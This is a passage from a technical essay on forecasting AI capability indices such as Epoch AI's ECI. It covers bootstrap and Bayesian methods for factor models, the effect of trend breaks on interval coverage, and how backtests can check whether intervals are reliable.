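The residual bootstrap doesn't work well with 16 residuals, because it can't draw a shock outside the range of those already seen. If the shocks were independent, the next one would fall outside that range with a probability of 2 in 17, or 12%. An interval that relied only on that range would have 88% coverage, however carefully the forecaster handled the factors. The true coverage is lower, because the 16 overlapping rows cover only four separate years, and a fifth independent value falls outside the range of four others 40% of the time.

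The overlap also makes the residuals about 20% too small on average. With 20 quarters of data, it is safer to draw the future shock from a Student's $t$ distribution with a corrected variance and use the bootstrap only for the errors in the coefficients and the factor. This again requires an assumption about the shape of the shock distribution, but 16 residuals are too few to estimate that shape.

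### Overlapping outcomes

Multiplying each regression residual by a separate random number also destroys the correlation between neighbouring rows. Djogbenou and colleagues offer two replacements for step 4. The block wild bootstrap divides the residuals into consecutive blocks and multiplies every residual in a block by the same random number, which preserves the correlation within the block. The dependent wild bootstrap smooths the random numbers over time, so the correlation doesn't stop abruptly at the end of a block.

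With 16 rows and blocks of four, each repetition draws only four random numbers. If each is 1 or −1, the bootstrap can produce only 16 different sets of regression errors, however many times the forecaster repeats it. The blocks also lose some of the overlap, since 3 of the 15 neighbouring pairs are split by a block boundary. Longer blocks would keep more of these pairs together but leave fewer random numbers. Djogbenou and colleagues prove that the block method works when the square of the block length is small compared with the number of periods, but here both are 16.

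### Why resampling whole quarters fails

Resampling whole quarters preserves correlation between series, but Gonçalves and Perron proved in 2018 that it sets the variance of the relevant factor error to exactly zero, whatever the size of the panel. The forecaster adds all 40 residuals from one randomly chosen quarter to another quarter's fitted values, which keeps the coding benchmarks' errors together. Several published studies have used this method.

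Resampling each quarter's residuals as a complete set fails because the residuals, weighted by their loadings, sum to zero in every quarter. This weighted sum determines how far noise moves the estimated factor, so moving a complete set to a different quarter leaves the estimate unchanged. The zero sum is also why Bai and Ng's estimate for correlated errors can't use every series.

In the two-series panel used earlier to illustrate principal components, both loadings are 0.89 and the factor is 1, 1, −1, −1. The first quarter's residuals are 0.45 and −0.45. Adding them to the third quarter's fitted values of −0.89 and −0.89 gives −0.45 and −1.34. With these loadings, the estimated factor is still −1 because the residuals cancel. A bootstrap that gives every series its own random number can instead flip the sign of only the second residual. The values then become −0.45 and −0.45, and the estimated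 factor is −0.5.

Resampling blocks of several quarters has the same defect, because the sum is zero in each quarter. In the 2018 simulations, coverage with whole-period resampling was about as poor as with the usual interval. An analyst could easily miss the failure, because the bootstrap runs without an error message and seems to show that factor error is unimportant.

### A remedy for correlated series

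Drawing separate random numbers for every series has the opposite weakness, because it makes the artificial errors independent across series. In the 2011 simulations with errors correlated across 50 series over 200 periods, the usual interval contained the true coefficient 14% of the time, and the bootstrap interval contained it 59% of the time.

The 2018 remedy generates each quarter's errors from an estimated covariance matrix $\tilde\Sigma$:

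$$e^*_t = \tilde\Sigma^{1/2}\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ contains one independent random number per series. The ordinary covariance matrix of the residuals won't do, because the weighted sums are zero in it as well and the factor error vanishes again. Gonçalves and Perron therefore keep the variances but set every covariance below a threshold to zero. The result isn't always a valid covariance matrix in a small sample, so they replace any eigenvalue that is negative or very small with a tiny positive number.

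With 50 series and 50 periods, this raised coverage for the coefficient from 70.5% to 87.9%. Estimating the bias from a formula and subtracting it gave coverage of at most 79.8%. In their application to US inflation, using data up to July 2008, the usual 90% interval for the coefficient on one commodity factor was −0.12 to −0.02, around an estimate of −0.067. The new bootstrap interval was −0.27 to −0.06, so the estimate lay close to its upper end.

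Thresholding is hard to use with 20 quarters. Two unrelated series will have a sample correlation outside ±0.45 about 5% of the time. If the forecaster sets the threshold at 0.45, about 30 of the example panel's 640 pairs from different blocks will pass it by chance. Nearly 40% of the 140 pairs within blocks will fail it, even though their true correlation is 0.5.

For an AI panel, it is better to use what the forecaster already knows about the blocks. The theorem accepts any sufficiently accurate estimate of the covariance matrix, so the forecaster can build one from the average correlation within blocks, $\rho$. The artificial errors are then

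$$e^*_{it} = \hat\sigma_i\left(\sqrt{\rho}\;u_{bt} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;v_{it}\right)$$

where $\hat\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the series' own error, $u_{bt}$ is a random number shared by the whole block and $v_{it}$ belongs to one series. This works only if the forecaster has drawn the blocks correctly. If coding and mathematics benchmarks share errors because the same companies work on both, the method will still understate the factor error.

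### Weak factors

The theory so far assumes that every factor moves most of the panel. A factor that moves only the compute and investment series may still forecast capability, but adding more benchmarks won't help measure it. *Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors* describes the strength of such a factor with an exponent $a$ between 0 and 1. The factor's signal grows in proportion to $N^{a}$, and the usual strong factor has $a = 1$.

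In the example panel, 16 of the 40 series belong to the compute and investment blocks, and 16 is about $40^{0.75}$. For a factor with $a = 0.75$, the ratio that controls the bias rises from 0.11 to $\sqrt{20}/40^{0.75}$, or 0.28. It rises to 0.45 if a strong factor is also present and the forecaster measures the bias as Gonçalves and Perron do. This is only an illustration, because $a$ describes what happens as a panel grows, and a forecaster cannot determine it from a single panel.

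The bootstrap has a practical advantage here because it reproduces the bias even if the forecaster doesn't know $a$. The theory still requires the weakest factor to have an exponent above one half. The paper also uses the bootstrap to correct the coefficients, by subtracting the average error across repetitions. It runs a second bootstrap inside each repetition of the first to find the distribution of the corrected coefficients. With 1,000 outer and 100 inner repetitions, this requires extracting the factors about 100,000 times, which is easy for a panel of 40 series.

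When two factors have similar strength, the data also barely determine which direction is the first factor and which is the second. The paper's diagnostic compares the rotation's variation across bootstrap samples with the coefficient's sampling error. When applied to US bond returns before 2004, it flagged the fourth factor's coefficient as unreliable for this reason. The example panel's second and third factors, which explain 11% and 8% of the variance, could easily have the same problem.

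### Adding a single series as a predictor

A forecaster may also want to predict with the part of one series that the factors don't explain. For example, training compute may have grown faster than the general pace of progress implies, and this excess might predict capability. *Confidence Intervals in Regressions with Estimated Factors and Idiosyncratic Components* (Fosten, 2017) showed that adding such a predictor makes the usual standard error for the factor's coefficient too small, even if $\sqrt T/N$ goes to zero.

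The extra error comes from the loading. To calculate the unexplained part, the forecaster subtracts the estimated loading times the factor, and the loading's error shrinks only as the number of periods grows. More series don't help. If $\gamma$ is the coefficient on the unexplained part and $\sigma_u^2$ its variance, the variance of the factor's coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \gamma^2\sigma_u^2}{T}$$

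while the usual formula includes only the first term. If the two terms are equal, a nominal 95% interval should have about 83% coverage. Fosten's simulations of that case gave 82.5% to 85.8%. In his worst case, coverage was 76.7%, and an adjusted standard error raised it to 91.3%.

Fosten expects forecast intervals to be wrong as well and leaves them to later work. But if the regression keeps all the factors, the problem does not affect the forecast. The factors and the unexplained part of training compute contain the same information as the factors and training compute itself, so both regressions give the same forecast. The forecaster can include training compute itself as an observed variable and use the ordinary formula. The adjustment matters for interpreting the factor's coefficient, or when some of the factors are dropped.

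### Estimating the factor and the forecast together

Extracting the factor first and fitting the regression afterwards creates the problem of passing error from one step to the next. A state-space model avoids it by treating the factor as one more unknown. For the example panel, such a model could be

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i F_t + e_{it}, \qquad F_t = \phi F_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu + \kappa F_t + v_{t+1}$$

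where $g_t$ is the quarterly rise in the ECI, $\phi$ is the share of the factor that survives from one quarter to the next, and $\kappa$ is the factor's effect on the next quarter's rise. Economists have long estimated small models of this kind by maximum likelihood, as Porqueddu notes. A Bayesian version adds a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown before seeing the data. A computer then repeats three steps thousands of times.

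1. Given the current loadings, variances and coefficients, draw a plausible path for the factor over the 20 quarters.
2. Given that path, draw new loadings, variances and coefficients.
3. Simulate the factor and the shocks for the next four quarters, and add up the rises in the ECI.

The forecaster discards the first repetitions, which depend on the starting values, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the remaining simulated rises as the ends of the interval. Each repetition uses a different value of today's factor, so the interval includes factor error without a separate term that might double-count it. The model uses quarterly rises, so its observations don't overlap, but the forecaster has to assume how the factor evolves, as with any iterated forecast.

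Missing scores need no special treatment, because the Kalman filter, which is normally used to draw the factor path, predicts each quarter's factor from the previous one and then corrects the prediction with whatever data exist. If the factor keeps half its value each quarter and the panel has the example's loadings and noise, the variance of the latest factor falls as more series have scores for that quarter.

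| Series reported for the latest quarter | Variance of the factor's error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.065 |
| 40 | 0.011 |

The forecast also moves towards the average when few series have reported, without the forecaster having to recalculate a slope.

These figures assume independent errors. If the six series are coding benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5, the correct variance is about 0.19, so a model that assumes independence understates it by a factor of three. Adding a small factor for each block would fix this but would introduce more unknowns. The filter also assumes that values are missing at random, which is doubtful for undisclosed training runs.

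### How much the prior matters

Two forecasters with moderately different priors will reach nearly the same answer with hundreds of observations, but they may not with 20 quarters. In the introductory forecast of 17 points, the factor is 1.5 and its coefficient is 4. A normal prior centred on zero pulls that coefficient towards zero by an amount that depends on the prior's standard deviation. The table assumes that the coefficient's standard error is 1.4 and keeps the other coefficients fixed.

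| Prior standard deviation of the coefficient | Forecast with 16 rows | Forecast with 160 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 17.0 |

In the example with 16 rows, the choice of prior moved the forecast by almost 4 points, while including factor error moved each end of the outcome interval by only 0.3 points. A wide prior is not necessarily neutral, because it treats a coefficient of 15 as quite plausible, even though one that large would imply very large swings in the ECI.

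The prior for the factor's persistence matters too. Economists often centre it near 1 for series in levels, which tend to change slowly. The example panel contains quarterly changes, so centring the prior near 1 would be a mistake. If the factor keeps half its value each quarter, it adds 6 points to next year's rise, but if it keeps 90%, it adds 11. The estimate of persistence from the 19 quarterly steps is so imprecise that a strong prior can easily outweigh the data.

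The forecaster should choose the priors before seeing the forecast and check that data simulated from them look like possible AI progress. Publishing the forecast under both a sceptical prior and a wide one also helps. If the sceptical prior gives 13 points and the wide one 17, readers can see that most of the factor's contribution depends on an assumption the data are too short to test.

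## Changes in trend and tests of coverage

Every interval so far assumes that the loadings and coefficients stay fixed throughout the sample and for another year after it. AI progress gives good reason to doubt this. The frontier on the ECI sped up at some point in 2024, and in November 2026 a new model scored well above the line that had fitted the previous two years.

### What a break does to an interval

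Suppose the index rises by 8 points a year in the first half of the sample and by 15 in the second, with a yearly shock of 4 points. A regression with only a constant, fitted to 16 independent rows, will forecast a rise of about 11.5 points, which is 3.5 too low. The change in pace also inflates the residuals from 4 points to 5.3. This makes the 95% interval for the outcome too wide, so it still covers about 96% of outcomes despite the low forecast. Nearly all the outcomes it misses will be above the interval. The interval for the conditional mean covers the new pace less than 20% of the time.

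A break in trend after the last row of data does not affect the residuals. The forecast is then 8 points, plus or minus about 8, when the true pace is 15, and the outcome interval has only about 60% coverage.

An unnoticed change in the factor's coefficient causes forecast error in proportion to the factor's distance from its average. If the coefficient falls from 4 to 2 and the forecaster doesn't notice, the forecast is 3 points too high when the factor is 1.5, but correct when the factor is at its average of zero.

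Changes in the loadings are harder to see. With one factor, the panel becomes

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i F_t + \delta_i D_t F_t + e_{it}$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and $\delta_i$ is the change in the loading of series $i$. The product $D_tF_t$ behaves like a second factor. If the changes are small and unrelated across series, they average out much as noise does. If a whole block changes, perhaps because companies stop competing on exam-style questions, principal components may find two factors where there is only one.

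If every loading rises in the same proportion, a forecaster can't detect the change from the panel, because the factor has no natural unit. If all the loadings rise by half, for example, a true factor value of 1.5 appears as 2.25, and a coefficient of 4 fitted before the break gives a forecast of 9 points instead of 6.

### How much the trend has changed

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates progress at 0.55 units a year, or about 13 to 16 ECI points, assuming a single linear trend. In the paper's test of that assumption, a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The date was deliberately chosen to make the test hard, because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out that month and soon became the leading models.

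The paper's breakpoint search found an acceleration in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just under the twofold threshold used in the paper's simulations. The finding calls for caution because the search also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none, on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the search never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 20% probability of acceleration to about 40%.

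Two later estimates by Epoch AI use the ECI itself.

| Source | Earlier pace per year | Later pace per year | When the pace changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.35 units (8 to 10 points) | 0.69 units (16 to 20 points) | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, two connected lines | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 8 April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, separate lines for two kinds of model | 6 points (non-reasoning) | 14 points (reasoning) | With the first reasoning models, September 2024 |

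The connected lines fit the 17 models that led the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The Bayes factor favoring them over a single line is 5.7, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% range was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

That whole range falls before the first reasoning models, perhaps because of the way the lines join. On 12 September 2024, the separate lines are at 137.3 for reasoning models and 132.6 for the others, a jump of almost 5 points. Connected lines can't include a jump, so they fit the difference by turning upwards earlier and climbing more steeply afterwards.

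An apparent dating error may also have moved the break earlier. The data behind the connected lines give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, which made it a leader at the time. In the September 2026 data, the May version scores only 127.2, and a version released in September 2024 scores 132.7. The older data seem to pair the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

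The earlier pace differs between the separate and connected lines mainly because their samples start at different times. The separate lines begin with GPT-4 in March 2023. The connected lines begin in December 2021, and their frontier rose at about 17 points a year until GPT-4, then by little more than 1 point over the next 13 months. The pace of 8.3 points a year averages these two periods. The fast early rise may not be real, though, because the first leader, Gopher, has an interval from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023.

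METR's time horizon also appears to have started growing faster in 2024, but in this case the test changed too. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR first estimated one doubling every seven months, then a much faster rate after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. If the new version stretches the old scale by a factor of 1.2, as Costa's comparison of seven systems suggested, that alone would shorten a doubling time of 7 months to 5.8. Built-in reasoning doesn't fully explain the timing here either, since *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning lie on it.

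### Four measures compared

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it tested eight curves, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the error over the next six months.

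On the first three measures, progress had accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test can't distinguish a jump to a new constant pace from continuing acceleration. The distinction matters a great deal for a forecast several years ahead.

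WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. A model gets only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

Three of the four measures accelerated, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Those three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can therefore train directly on the results. They also overlap, since the ECI draws on mathematics benchmarks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the possibility that a shared measurement artefact produced the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon. For a factor model, the measure that did not accelerate is the useful one, because it helps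 show whether the change was general. If coding and mathematics series sped up and others did not, the change was in the loadings or in a second factor, and a single index will wrongly show it as a change in all capabilities.

The comparison also gives the separate lines an advantage that a real forecaster would not have had. Its test on the ECI starts in June 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model, so nobody could have known then that this would be the right way to divide the data.

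The frontier can also change pace because a different company takes the lead. In a comment on the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI alone, and that Anthropic's models did not accelerate similarly until late 2025. The September 2026 scores roughly fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by 22 points a year from then to June 2026, though these rates depend on the end points chosen. A forecaster who models only the frontier would not see such a change until Anthropic overtook the leader.

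### Claude Fable 5.2 as a test of the trend

Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to 13 leading models, the last from June 2026, and published the line extended to January 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The line's value for that date is 167.9, so the model scored about 6 points above it, or five months of progress at the trend's pace.

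Whether 6 points is a lot depends on whether the interval covers only the trend line, as a slope interval does, or also the scatter of new scores around it. The first two of these three 90% intervals for 9 November come from applying the ordinary regression formulas to the 13 scores.

| What the interval covers | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| The trend line, ordinary formula | 166.4 to 169.3 |
| A new leader's score, ordinary formula | 165.4 to 170.4 |
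| A new leader's score, with the index recalculated from resampled data | 164.4 to 173.9 |

By the ordinary formula, the score is more than four standard errors above the forecast. It lies almost exactly on the upper limit of Epoch AI's published interval, and because 174 is rounded, the score could be on either side of that limit.

The published interval is nearly twice as wide because it also allows for error that the leaders' scores share, such as a stretched scale. That error grows as the line extends further into the future. The interval should include uncertainty about the scale because Epoch AI changed its method after the line was fitted and before the score was calculated. The stretch would do no harm if later scores kept it.

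The miss is also large compared with the uncertainty in a single score. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of about ±3.2 points. If the interval for Fable 5.2 is similar, its lower end is still almost 3 points above the line.

However, the change of method weakens the comparison. Scores of models stronger than GPT-4 changed by about 1 point on average, but those of leading models may have changed more. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. This 3-point increase could come from the new method, further test results or both. If Fable 5.2's score contains a similar increase, the miss shrinks to about 3 points, well inside the published interval. A fair test would require refitting the line to the 13 leaders' scores under the new method.

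Anthropic's own recent pace of 22 points a year, extended from Claude Fable 5, gives a closer forecast of about 172 for November. The score therefore fits a second break at Anthropic better than it fits the old frontier trend, but the evidence is thin. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point", and Anthropic's pace is estimated from only two models.

A jump in the index may also overstate the change in useful ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

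### Testing coverage with backtests

To test whether a method's intervals are reliable, the forecaster has to apply the method at many past dates and count how often the interval contained the outcome, because one surprising score isn't enough evidence.

1. Load the data exactly as they stood on that date, including gaps and scores that later changed.
2. Choose the series, using only benchmarks that existed and looked useful at the time.
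3. Standardise the series, choose the number of factors and extract them again.
4. Refit the regression to the outcomes known by then, and record the forecast and the interval.
5. When the outcome arrives, record whether it fell inside, and by how much it missed if it didn't.

An easy mistake in a backtest is to extract the factors once from the full sample and re-estimate only the regression at each forecast date. The loadings would then contain information from the future, and the backtest would hide the damage a break does.

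Saved copies of the data matter for the ECI because revisions can change which model leads. In data through December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3. The forecaster must also decide in advance whether to test the forecast against the first published score or a later revision. First scores suit a test of what readers would have seen, while revised scores are closer to the underlying capability.

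A backtest can check only intervals for the outcome, because nobody observes the conditional mean.

Even for outcomes, ten forecasts reveal very little. If a 95% interval is perfectly calibrated and the forecasts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

A single miss in ten is therefore no evidence against the method. Even a good method would miss two or more times in ten about 9% of the time. The table shows how hard it is to tell a good method from a bad one.

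| True coverage | No misses in 10 | One miss | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 32% | 9% |
| 90% | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 80% | 11% | 27% | 62% |

An interval with only 80% coverage will miss at most once in ten forecasts more than a third of the time. A forecaster needs about 27 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting such an interval, while keeping the chance of wrongly rejecting one with 95% coverage to at most 5%. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 95% takes about 150. Leaving factor error out of the outcome interval in the base example lowers coverage from 95% to 94.6%, a difference too small for any backtest of AI forecasts to detect.

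Overlap further reduces the number of independent tests, since ten quarterly forecasts of a four-quarter rise span just over three years. Forecasts one quarter ahead give more independent tests, but good coverage at one quarter doesn't guarantee good coverage at four, because a wrong trend causes larger forecast errors over a longer horizon.

The size of a miss carries more information than the fact of one. The interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing, and lower is better:

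$$\text{score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance outside the interval})$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the interval and $\alpha$ is the intended miss rate, which is 0.10 for a 90% interval. For Fable 5.2, the ordinary regression interval was 5.1 points wide and missed by 3.6, so it scores about 77. The published interval was 9.5 points wide and scores about 11. The narrower interval would score better whenever a model landed near the line, but by only 4.5 points, so it would take about 15 such models to offset the Fable 5.2 miss. With so few forecasts, a ranking by this score can depend on a single outcome.

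### Methods for an unstable trend

The simplest response to a break is to drop the old data, but this makes the estimate noisier. The next table shows the typical error in the estimated yearly pace under two assumptions. The pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year, and each quarter has an independent shock of 2 points, which combine to give the yearly shock of 4.

| Data used | No break | Break 8 quarters ago | Break 4 quarters ago |
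|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 quarters | 1.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Last 12 quarters | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Last 8 quarters | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Last 4 quarters | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average of the 20-quarter and 8-quarter estimates | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

No window is best in every column, and the forecaster doesn't know which column applies. Choosing the window that would have worked best in the past is also risky, because the past contains about one break.

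Short windows also work much better for estimating the average pace than for estimating the rest of the model. With eight quarters of data and a four-quarter horizon, the regression has only four rows from which to estimate three coefficients. A workable compromise is to estimate the loadings and the factor's coefficient from all 20 quarters, and the constant from recent quarters only. This assumes that the break affected only the average pace.

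Shortening the sample makes factor error relatively less important, because coefficient error grows while the number of series stays the same. In the worked example with independent rows, factor error widens the interval for the conditional mean by 11% with 20 quarters of data and by about 4.5% with eight.

Averaging forecasts from different models avoids relying on a single estimation window. In the table, the average of the long and short estimates is never the best or the worst choice. The interval around an average has to include the disagreement between the models. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the old frontier pace of 14 points a year and to Anthropic's recent 22. The average forecast is 18 points, and the disagreement adds 4² = 16 to the variance, as much as a yearly shock of 4 points does, so the interval becomes about 41% wider. Averaging can't help with a break that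 every model misses, and models fitted to the same few years usually miss the same breaks.

A forecaster can also allow for future breaks. One well-supported break in about five years of ECI data suggests, very roughly, a one-in-five chance of another in any given year. If a break would change the pace by 7 points a year, in either direction and at a random time during the year, the possibility of one adds 0.2 × 7² / 3 = 3.3 to the variance. With a yearly shock of 4 points, the outcome interval should be about 10% wider, compared with 2% for factor error in the base example. If the regression's residuals already span a break, they include some of this variance, so adding all of it would count that part twice.

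Conformal intervals use past forecast errors instead of a formula for the error. The forecaster sets the half-width so that the intended share of past absolute errors would have fallen within it. With $n$ past errors, even setting the half-width to the largest one guarantees coverage of only $n/(n+1)$, so a 95% interval needs at least 19 errors. The guarantee also assumes that past and future errors are interchangeable, and a break in trend violates that assumption.

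Adaptive conformal intervals respond by changing the target after each outcome. If $a_t$ is the miss rate that the forecaster aims for at time $t$, the update is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(0.05 - \text{miss}_t)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\gamma = 0.05$, one miss cuts the target from 5% to 0.25%, and it takes 19 hits in a row to bring it back. Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches 5% whatever happens to the trend.

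With these settings, the method guarantees an average miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target only after 400 forecasts. After a single miss, it requires an interval that covers 99.75% of past errors. Estimating that interval takes 399 past errors, so with only 16 the interval becomes infinitely wide unless the forecaster assumes a shape for the error distribution. The method also responds late to a break in trend. With a four-quarter horizon, a break at the start of 2027 might not register as a miss until the end of that year, by which time the forecaster would have issued three more forecasts with the old interval.
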